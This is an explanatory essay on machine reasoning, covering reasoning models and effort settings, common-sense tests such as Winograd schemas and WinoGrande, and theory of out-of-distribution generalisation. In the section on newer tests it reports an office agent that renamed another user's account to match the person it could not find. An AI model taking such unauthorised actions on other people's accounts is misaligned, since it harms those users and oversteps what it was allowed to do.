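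Booch and colleagues offered a list of research questions rather than a design. They drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and programs that use logic, search and planning. They saw a flaw in it, since human intuition includes some grasp of causes and common sense, which they thought machine learning lacked. Their most useful suggestion was that a machine should think slowly when the fast method finds no answer, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone will need an explanation. To make that choice, the machine would need some ability to assess the problem and its own competence, which they called introspection.

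### Reasoning models and the effort setting

OpenAI's language model o1, the first big commercial success with slow thinking in machines, used none of these designs. By late 2024, OpenAI had trained it to write a very long chain of thought before answering. o1 scored 83% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, against about 13% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. In the newspaper article *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio (2024) described this as a form of "internal deliberation" and thought there was a chance that AI was on the brink of matching human reasoning.

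Companies soon made the amount of deliberation adjustable. OpenAI's setting runs from "none" to "max", according to *Exstill* (2026), and customers pay for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes while thinking. *Exstill* reports that raising the effort setting of the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with the model writing about 2.5 times as many tokens.

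The value of the extra thinking varies a lot between tasks. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models that set up simulations of moving mechanical parts. With thinking switched on, some kinds of error became three to five times rarer, although some models took more than ten times as long to answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models, and that higher thinking settings often produced only small gains in accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested tasks that require working out what other people believe or want, and found that a model without built-in reasoning could outperform a reasoning model when given a simple prompt to think step by step.

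### Did scale make the biases unnecessary?

On one reading, reasoning models prove that scale was enough. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained their first reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. They didn't have to add a separate world model, a causal diagram or a set of if-then rules. Bengio himself called longer thinking a new form of "computational scaling". In 2023, Bengio and Hu had written that "further scaling is unlikely to resolve these reliability issues". They meant larger models, so the success of longer thinking doesn't strictly refute them, but it came without the new architecture they recommended.

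On the other reading, a written chain of thought is one of the biases Bengio wanted. Each sentence involves only a few concepts, is drawn from a much larger internal state and influences the next sentence, much as cₜ does in his equation. He wrote in 2017 that combining such small states in sequence is "basically what reasoning is about". *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly describes human deliberation as a long chain of thought whose steps each briefly occupy a shared mental workspace. It treats deliberation as a learned habit that doesn't require a separate System 2.

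Language models only partly resemble Bengio's design. A language model can use its whole text and the internal results it has already computed, so it isn't confined to a few concepts at a time. Writing in sentences also doesn't force a model to look for causes, since it can write out the GDP equation as easily as a law of physics.

The effort setting gives some evidence for the second reading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved by nine points between the two settings while its size and training data stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. But it also did more computation, and that alone might have helped.

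*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers had a reasoning model skip its thinking and instead make several independent attempts at each problem. On MiniF2F, a set of mathematical problems whose proofs a computer can check, at least one attempt succeeded on 36.4% of problems. A single attempt with full thinking succeeded on 34.8% and used almost four times as many tokens. When a program can identify the correct answer, many quick attempts can therefore replace one long chain of reasoning. The result is also relevant to Booch and colleagues' question, because working on one line of thought at a time brought no advantage here. But most everyday problems have no such checker, so a model has to find its own mistakes.

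The first reading is right that very large gains in mathematics did not require the more elaborate structures Bengio and Oltramari proposed. The second is right that scale worked through a particular format, which spreads a problem over many small steps in words. This format is a much weaker bias than the ones Goyal and Bengio listed, and it became this useful only with large-scale training. Their other proposals could still help where data are scarce or reliability matters most. In September 2025, *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025) credited AI reasoning with "outstanding progress over past year" but still noted "some incoherences".

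### Where the likeness to System 2 breaks down

Like people, reasoning models tend to spend longer on problems that people find hard. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises work by de Varda and colleagues, who compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with human response times on seven kinds of task. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven tasks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

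This doesn't show that people and models think in the same way. Two systems can behave alike but work quite differently, which one critic, also cited by Hu and Wang, illustrated by comparing a bird with a car. The pattern also isn't unique to reasoning models. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, timed 120 people as they chose the better of two explanations for events in short stories. After controlling for text length, Arthur found correlations from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model told to think step by step, reached 0.20, which wasn't reliably lower than the 0.33 of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

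Many reasoning models use a single network for both fast and slow thinking, although the names "System 1" and "System 2" suggest two separate parts. Users of the Qwen3 models, for instance, can turn thinking on or off without changing the weights. Other systems, such as GPT-5, send each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Since many psychologists now doubt that people have two systems, a single network that thinks for a shorter or longer time may be closer to human thinking than the popular two-system picture is.

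A clearer difference is that people shift between fast and slow thinking as a situation demands, while a developer or user usually chooses a model's effort setting in advance. Within that setting, the model still writes more for harder problems. Hu and Wang found that two open models from OpenAI used almost the same number of tokens for arithmetic at low, medium and high effort. They concluded that the setting limits a model's effort and that training determines how the model uses effort within that limit. This may not hold for every model, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writes much more at its higher setting.

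Models might eventually decide for themselves when to think more, as Booch and colleagues hoped. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort and other measures. Effort ratings generally predicted wrong answers better than confidence ratings did, and they were most informative on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. A program could use such ratings to decide when to allow more thinking, though the researchers don't claim that the models were really observing themselves.

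Memory works differently too. People doing sums in their heads have to keep partial results in working memory, but a model writes them down and can refer back to them, so it is more like a person with pencil and paper.

The written steps may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as a chain of thought on some tasks, and others in which models reasoned without writing any words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) discouraged a small reasoning model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm", which suggest second thoughts, and the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems barely changed. People's explanations can mislead in a similar way, as Wason's card puzzle suggested. A sensible explanation from a person or a model is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be right.

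Finally, more thinking doesn't reliably protect a model from manipulation. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 AI shopping agents each choose six products in a simulated online grocery store. Some agents saw a product already selected for them, and others saw a social-influence cue. High reasoning effort made the agents less likely, on average, to go along with the preselected product but more likely to follow the social cue. The first effect was concentrated in flagship models and the second in smaller ones, so raising the reasoning effort of a smaller model to protect it from manipulation might well make it more susceptible.

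## Common sense and where it fits

Most people can buy groceries, load a car or answer the door without much deliberation. AI researchers call the ability behind these tasks common sense, and Oltramari counts it as high-level reasoning applied to the everyday world. Others define it differently, some as quick and effortless, which is hard to reconcile with a definition inspired by slow thinking.

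### Rival definitions

The computer scientist John McCarthy published one of the first definitions of common sense in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He wrote that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. For example, a program that has a map and is told that a driver's usual street to work is closed for a parade should conclude without prompting that nobody can drive to the office that way, even if the program isn't planning a trip itself.

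Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on conclusions that are reasonable but not guaranteed. The driver assumes that the next street is open and the parade will end by evening, and either guess could be wrong. They explain common sense mostly through examples. People know that a polyester shirt can't replace the lettuce in a salad, and a robot waiter should know not to pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it. One obstacle they list is that a few cases come up very often while a vast number come up rarely, so programmers can't prepare a machine for each one.

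*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively in pursuit of ordinary practical goals. Knowledge and inference alone are not enough. Suppose a parade blocks the road. A sensible driver remembers getting round some roadworks last month and turns at the next corner. A driver who could explain all about parades but waited at the barrier until this one ended would have commonsense knowledge without common sense. Brachman and Levesque compare many AI systems to "fact calculators", which draw conclusions but leave the goals in the user's head.

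In a chapter for the OECD, Cheke, Halina and Crosby treat common sense as a set of basic spatial, causal and social skills, many of which animals share. A cat that sees a mouse run into a tunnel may wait at the entrance or run to the other end, because it understands that the mouse still exists. A driver at a parade needs a mental map of the streets, and should also expect that a child may follow a ball into the road.

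Unlike McCarthy's definition, Oltramari's requires the situation to be new. A driver who meets a parade for the first time and uses experience of roadworks to get round it shows common sense, and should also cope with a marathon or a fallen tree. But taking the same detour round the same parade every June is a routine. Brachman and Levesque would probably agree, since they think common sense comes into play when something unusual interrupts a routine.

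These differences affect how to test a machine. A program that answers questions about parades could meet McCarthy's criteria but not Brachman and Levesque's, and the cat would meet those of Cheke and her colleagues without being able to answer any questions.

### Quick or slow?

Turning at the next corner takes the driver a second or two. In their book *Machines Like Us*, Brachman and Levesque insist that common sense is this fast. TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* quotes them as writing that "it's not common sense if it takes a sizable amount of mental effort". But Oltramari modelled his definition of high-level reasoning on System 2, the slow and effortful kind of thinking. If high-level reasoning has to be slow, most everyday common sense doesn't qualify.

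One option is to treat common sense as two layers, with memory supplying a quick answer and slower thought correcting it when something unexpected happens. A driver blocked by a parade turns at the next corner, and works out which bridge is still open only after finding that street blocked too. This matches Evans and Stanovich's view that fast thinking supplies the default answer. Both accounts have the same weakness, because slow thinking can't correct a mistake that nobody notices. For example, a driver who knows a good detour may follow it without realising that it leads to where the floats are lining up.

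Brachman and Levesque instead describe a sequence in which routine comes first, common sense takes over when the routine breaks down, and deeper analysis follows only if common sense finds no plausible action. Working out the bridges would therefore be analysis. They think common sense doesn't fit neatly into either of Kahneman's systems, and they cite the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who placed it on a continuum between intuition and analysis. This describes the driver well, who has to think about the blocked street, but only briefly. However, it doesn't explain how the driver picks last month's roadworks out of everything they remember, which Brachman and Levesque list as an open question.

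The simplest solution is to drop the link to System 2. Oltramari's definition doesn't mention speed or effort, and he names System 2 only as its inspiration. Even Evans and Stanovich treat slowness as typical of deliberate thinking rather than essential to it. They consider cognitive decoupling central, and a quick decision can still involve some of it, as when the driver briefly pictures the next street while looking at the blocked one.

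Dropping the link removes one reason to expect that machines which deliberate well will also have common sense. A model that needed two minutes of chain of thought to find the detour might meet Oltramari's definition, but it would fail Brachman and Levesque's and be little use to a car approaching the barrier. Dropping the link still seems better, because a definition that kept it would exclude most of common sense.

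### How a Winograd schema works

Levesque proposed the best-known test of machine common sense in 2010. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), objected that this rewards deception, since programs could get through a short conversation with jokes and evasions. They preferred questions with one obvious answer, such as what "it" refers to in this sentence:

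"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a *Winograd schema*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave an early example in 1972. In his pair, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence.

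Both nouns have to suit the pronoun, so that grammar doesn't determine which one it refers to. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the special word, such as "choose the nearest noun", will therefore be right only half the time on average.

The sentences also had to be "Google-proof", meaning that simple statistics about which words occur together wouldn't give the answer. Levesque and colleagues rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus, they changed the racecar to a delivery truck, because "racecar" and "fast" so often go together.

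The test's designers argued that it required thinking because "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts, so word statistics shouldn't reveal which noun is correct. The reader has to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small, which the sentence leaves out. They called using such background knowledge thinking, even though they wanted the sentences to be so easy that readers wouldn't notice any ambiguity. They described answering as a "System 1" activity, so they thought that fast thinking could involve real reasoning.

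The test's weak point was the assumption about statistics. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that people would find clever brute-force ways to solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a history written partly by the test's designers, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues concede that he was right.

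Good schemas were also hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard set grew to only 285 sentences. Researchers usually report results on the first 273.

### WinoGrande and the rise in scores

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems. Most of the programs used hand-built knowledge that didn't carry over to new examples. The best scored 58%, and the organisers awarded no prize, according to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

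Language models soon did much better with a simple method. A program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and the model calculates which version is more probable text, without being given a rule about containers. By 2019, models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the test. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected in *WinoGrande* (2019) that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the sentences.

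They paid online workers to write a much larger set of questions. Each worker drew a topic from a random how-to article to keep the sentences varied. Three other people checked each question, and about 53,000 passed.

A program called AfLite then removed questions that were too easy for a machine. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. AfLite trained 64 very simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a random 10,000 questions, and had each predict the answers to the rest. Every question received a score:

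score = correct predictions ÷ all predictions for that question

In each round, AfLite discarded up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions with scores of at least 0.75, then trained new classifiers. It stopped when it found fewer than 500 to remove. The idea is that if such crude classifiers can usually find the answer, the question probably contains a giveaway pattern. One rejected sentence was about a monkey that loved balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model only has to match "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved. In a sentence that survived, one person woke at nine and another at six, and the model has to work out which had less time to get ready for school.

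WinoGrande's filtered set had 12,282 questions. People answered 94% correctly, and the best model 79.1%. Training on WinoGrande also raised RoBERTa's score on the easier, original Winograd schemas to 90.1%.

The table shows how scores rose. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites the GPT-4 score from OpenAI, and the other scores come from Kocijan and colleagues.

| System | Original schemas | WinoGrande |
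|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program (2018) | 57.1% | – |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 70.7% | – |
| BERT, trained on similar problems (2019) | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande (2019) | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5, trained on WinoGrande and other tests (2021) | – | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | – | 87.5% |
| People | about 92% | 94% |

Kocijan and colleagues found flaws in WinoGrande too. Some questions could be solved by word association, and others were hard to understand. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because "the ___ were square", which gives the answer away because the sentence has already called the tablecloths square. They also found that 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin. Without the twin, a rule that ignores the special word may do better than chance.

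### Did the models have common sense?

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave a model credit only if it got both sentences of a pair right. This rule lowered the score for guessing from 50% to 25% and RoBERTa's score on the original schemas from 89.7% to 79.4%.

Some fall was inevitable, but its size shows how the errors were spread across the pairs. Let p be the share of single sentences the model gets right, and q the share of pairs in which it gets both right. If the model never misses both sentences of a pair, then p = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2p − 1. With p = 0.897, this gives q = 0.794, the score Elazar and colleagues report. So RoBERTa got at least one sentence right in every pair. In about a fifth of the pairs it got exactly one right, which means it chose the same noun both times despite the changed word.

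Some of the sentences also contained unintended clues to the answer. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the text, RoBERTa still chose correctly 60.7% of the time on the original schemas, against 53.1% on WinoGrande. They also found that models with no training on schemas did no better than chance under the stricter scoring, and concluded that most of the progress had come from training on the task.

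GPT-3's results count against that conclusion. It was given at most a few dozen examples of the task, yet it scored 88.3% on the original schemas and 77.7% on WinoGrande. Elazar and colleagues point out that its training text included some of the original sentences, but few WinoGrande questions seem to have leaked. Gevers and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1.1% of WinoGrande's validation questions appear online, and they found that memorisation had little effect in their own tests of other models.

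The designers decided that the challenge had failed. Kocijan and colleagues write that it was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. The designers had assumed that a machine would need the background knowledge people seem to use. But a machine could solve 37 of the 273 sentences using simple word patterns, and the set barely covered subjects such as ethics, crafts or what one person believes about another's beliefs. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice.

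They are right that the test was too narrow, but this doesn't show that the models had no common sense. In 2012 Levesque and colleagues agreed with Turing that behaviour comes first, and accepted that statistical methods might work. Morgenstern later told Communications of the ACM that the statistics of text reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists", which seems fair. Under Oltramari's definition, RoBERTa generalised from experience to many new sentences, but it wasn't robust, because it overlooked the decisive word in a fifth of pairs.

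### Newer tests

Gevers and colleagues tested robustness by rewording the WinoGrande validation questions so that the blank came at the end. Every model's overall score fell.

| Model | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |

The wording may not explain the whole fall, because the scoring changed too. The researchers compared the probabilities of the words after the blank when they used the original wording, but compared the probabilities of the two answers when they used the new wording. Scoring can affect results a lot. Google had reported 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B on WinoGrande, nearly 18 points above the score in the table, and that gap is larger than any model's drop after rewording.

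No type of knowledge was consistently the most affected by rewording. Llama 2 70B's score fell eleven points on social questions and four on physical ones, while Gemma 2 27B's fell six on social questions and fifteen on physical ones.

None of these models is a reasoning model, and the method reads their probabilities without letting them write anything first, so it measures something closer to fast thinking. Newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, helped write the new wordings, but Gevers and colleagues didn't test these newer models on the questions.

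Kocijan and colleagues recommended larger tasks, such as carrying out a new job from verbal instructions, which would also suit Brachman and Levesque's definition better. One such test gave AI agents 175 office tasks, such as arranging meetings and reimbursing travel bills. Around the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus reported in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that the best agent, running on Claude 3.5, completed 24%. One agent couldn't find the person it needed on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's. Any office worker would know that renaming someone else doesn't help them reach the right person. Many of the tasks also required skill with software, so the 24% doesn't measure common sense alone.

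These models were old by December 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. This is especially true for reasoning models, because their extra thinking helps much more on some tasks than on others.

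## Generalising beyond the training distribution

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande after training on other questions from the same collection. Mathematicians can prove a good deal about scores on questions from the same source as the training data, but much less about scores on questions from a different source, which is the case that matters for high-level reasoning.

### Error on one distribution

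Let D be a distribution of cases, f(x) the right answer to a case x, and h the rule that a model has learned. The *expected error* of h on D is the probability that h gets a case from D wrong:

err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn at random from D

If D consists of photographs of cows and camels, an expected error of 0.05 means that the rule mislabels one photograph in twenty on average.

Nobody has all the cases, so researchers estimate this number from a test set. The usual theory assumes that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) quote another researcher who called this assumption "the big lie in machine learning". They point out that developers often make it true by shuffling their data. For example, the handwritten digits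 in the MNIST dataset came from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's makers mixed them so that the training and test sets would be alike. The cases a model handles once it is in use are not mixed with its training data in this way, so they may differ from it.

If the assumption holds, a simple rule that fits many examples is probably accurate. Suppose a rule takes k bits to describe and makes no mistakes on n training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

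err_D(h) ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

This is the *Occam bound*, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof. In its simplest form, the proof starts with a bad rule, meaning one whose true error is more than ε. The chance that this rule gets all n examples right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε). In a suitable code, at most 2ᵏ rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so the chance that any bad rule among them gets all n examples right is at most 2ᵏe^(−nε). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

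For k = 100, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, and dividing by 10,000 gives about 0.7%. So if a 100-bit rule fits all 10,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that it will be wrong on at most about 0.7% of new cases from D.

The guarantee applies only to D. The proof works because a rule with a high error on D would probably have made mistakes on examples from D. The rule's error on another distribution, D′, could be anything from 0% to 100%, because those examples don't test it.

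Yang and colleagues give a small example in which the task is to accept a string if it consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else makes no errors on the training set. But it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer correct string.

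### How training picks the wrong rule

In that example, the right and wrong rules do equally well in training, but a shortcut can also do better than the right rule. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a model that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Suppose the model can judge by shape, which is right 90% of the time everywhere, or by background ("green means cow"), which is right 95% of the time in the training photographs but only 20% of the time elsewhere.

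| | Shape rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 10,000 training photographs | 1,000 | 500 |
| Mistakes on 10,000 photographs from elsewhere | 1,000 | 8,000 |

A learner that minimises training error picks the background rule. More photographs from the same places only make this choice more certain, because the shape rule is then less likely to have the lower training error by chance.

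Letting the learner use both clues doesn't help. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 14% of the training photographs. The background is right in 9.5% of all training photographs (0.95 × 0.10) and the shape in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90), so the best policy in training is to trust the background whenever they disagree. Elsewhere, the rules disagree on 74% of photographs, with the shape right in 72% of all photographs and the background in 2%.

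A few unusual photographs would help much more. If a share q of the training set came from elsewhere, the background rule's accuracy on the whole set would be 0.95 − 0.75q. This falls below 0.90 once q exceeds 1/15, so the learner would switch to the shape rule if about 7% of the training photographs came from elsewhere.

Real networks behave in much the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues trained one to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but changed a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict at most 75% of them. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, far worse than guessing. The same kind of network scored 73.0% in the test when it was trained and tested on grey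 digits, so it was able to learn the shapes.

Models that write out intermediate steps can still learn shortcuts that fail outside the training distribution. Yang and colleagues trained small language models to work out arithmetic expressions step by step. In one experiment, a value that appeared earlier in the steps always matched the final answer in training but not in the test. The accuracy of a model that could read all its earlier steps fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its test answers repeated the planted value. A model that could read only the subproblem it was working on scored 87.3%.

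### Five kinds of change

"Out of distribution" covers any difference between D and D′. The table separates five kinds of change that call for different abilities.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs | A model trained on cows in fields sees cows on beaches |
| The relation of input to answer | A spam filter gets a new user, who wants the newsletters that earlier users marked as spam |
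| The combination of parts | A model that knows red cubes and blue balls sees a blue cube |
| The length | A model that has copied strings of ten letters has to copy a thousand a's |
| The complexity of the solution | A model that has learned to read IV and XX has to read LXXXIX |

A perfect rule stays perfect when only the inputs change, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. But no fixed rule can suit everyone if the relation between inputs and correct labels changes from one user to another. A spam filter can't predict that a new user likes newsletters until it gets some information about that user, so its mistakes before then aren't a failure to generalise.

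Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, point out that length differs from complexity, since a long string of identical letters requires hardly any reasoning, while a short logic puzzle may require many steps. They propose defining reasoning ability as maintaining performance when the simplest solution is more complex than any in training. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the solution. Nobody can compute that length in general, so in practice they count things such as reasoning steps.

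Samiei and colleagues argue that more data can never be enough for a system to generalise beyond its training distribution, because someone can always set a problem more complex than any in the training set. This is true of multiplication, which has no largest problem, but not of their main example, because standard Roman numerals stop at 3,999 and a table could list them all.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

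The *no-free-lunch theorems* of the 1990s show that no learning method works whatever the world is like. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with an example. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is therefore wrong half the time on average.

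The weak point is the assumption that every history is equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that a green sky tomorrow would then be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue sky. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that giving every history the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They think the valid lesson is only that any method that turns data into predictions must have an inductive bias.

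A preference for simple rules is a good bias for much of the real world. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues show that real datasets are far more regular than random ones. They also found that networks designed for images could learn from tables rearranged as images, on subjects such as airline delays. So one general bias may suit many unrelated subjects.

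However, Goldblum and colleagues distinguish this problem from failure outside the training distribution, where a preference for simple rules may not help. A large patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of a cow, so a learner with that preference may use the green to identify cows. Generalising to a new distribution also requires an assumption about what the old and new cases have in common. Goyal and Bengio's preference for rules about causes is one example.

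### Assumptions that help

One option is to assume that some available rule works well in both places. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved what follows from this. Let S be the source of the training data and T the new target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ½d is the largest difference, for any pair of rules the learner could choose, between how often the two rules disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single rule achieves.

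Suppose the learner can choose only the shape rule or the background rule. The two rules disagree on 14% of the training photographs and 74% of the other photographs, so ½d = 0.60. The shape rule has the lower total error, 0.10 + 0.10, so λ = 0.20. The bound on the background rule's error on the other photographs is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85, and its real error is 0.80. The bound on the shape rule's error is 0.90, although its real error is 0.10.

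So the bound correctly signals a problem, but it gives the worse rule the better guarantee. Its practical advantage is that an engineer can estimate ½d from new, unlabelled photographs. Estimating λ requires labels from the new place, and without them the engineer has to assume that a good common rule exists.

Arjovsky and colleagues instead look for a rule that stays *invariant*, which means that it relates to the answer in the same way in every environment. They judge a rule by its worst error in any environment e:

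err_OOD(h) = max over e of err_e(h)

Invariant Risk Minimization keeps training data from different sources separate rather than shuffling it together. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, so the learner should discard it. The method looks for a way to represent the photographs so that the same classifier is best for every source. On coloured digits, its test accuracy was 66.9%, against 17.1% for ordinary training. Its training accuracy was lower, at 70.8% against 87.4%, because it discarded colour, which was a useful cue in training.

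This result has not carried over well to practice. The method's main proof covers only linear relationships and requires varied training environments. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) notes that later researchers found cases where invariance methods fail. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison in which carefully tuned ordinary training beat many specialised methods on image benchmarks. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed the invariance method, ran the comparison.

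Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume much less about how environments are related. They treat whole environments as random draws from a pool and assume that a single rule has a tolerable error, say 30%, in all of them. They ask how many environments a learner must sample to find a rule that is tolerable in nearly all the others.

The Occam argument gives a rough answer if we treat countries as examples. Suppose a 100-bit driving rule proves tolerable in all n countries sampled, with enough data from each to be sure. Then, with 95% confidence, it is intolerable in at most a fraction 72.3/n of the pool. Reducing that fraction to 10% would take 723 countries, which is more than exist. Dwork and colleagues prove sharper results, and far fewer countries can be enough when the environments are alike. But their results still rely on the i.i.d.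 assumption, applied to environments instead of cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover a country unlike any in the pool.

### Is every test case extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, dispute the popular view that generalisation means either filling gaps between known points (*interpolation*) or going beyond them (*extrapolation*), and that models are good only at interpolation. They use a common definition, by which a new case is interpolation if it lies inside the *convex hull* of the training data. For points on a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

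Images have thousands of dimensions, one for each number that describes a pixel, so the hull of the training data contains almost no new points. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion when d = 100. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. Even when they kept only 30 of the 512 numbers in a trained network's internal description of each image, only 1% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull. They concluded that current models are nearly always extrapolating, and that this indicates little about how well the models generalise.

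Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the data vary in far fewer ways than the number of dimensions suggests. A new example can lie between known ones without being on a straight line between them, just as a village on a curved road can lie between its neighbours. He compressed the internal representations of several small image networks to eight numbers or fewer, with little loss of accuracy, and most test images then fell inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points appear to be inside the hull when they aren't. For example, no corner of a many-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but some corners can appear to when the cube is flattened into a picture.

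The answer therefore depends on how one describes the data, and neither side's description is the only correct one. Bonnasse-Gahot also found a more useful measure than the hull, the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. Networks were more accurate when this distance was small, whether or not the test image was inside the hull.

The concept of being out of distribution still holds. Balestriero and colleagues' test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the Occam bound applies to them whether or not they lie inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even in the i.i.d. case. The argument does show that saying a model only interpolated is a poor objection to a good result, and that extrapolation is poor evidence of reasoning.

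### Models trained on much of the internet

A more serious difficulty is that the definitions refer to D, and for most large language models nobody outside the developer knows what D is. The training text comes from a vast and changing collection of sources. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, so there isn't a single distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust just because a benchmark resembles its training data.

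Such breadth is also an advantage. If a model was trained on photographs from everywhere, they probably included plenty of cows on beaches, and about 7% was enough to defeat the shortcut in the example above. The model's success on beaches helps its users but, as with the wine bottle, shows little about how it handles novelty.

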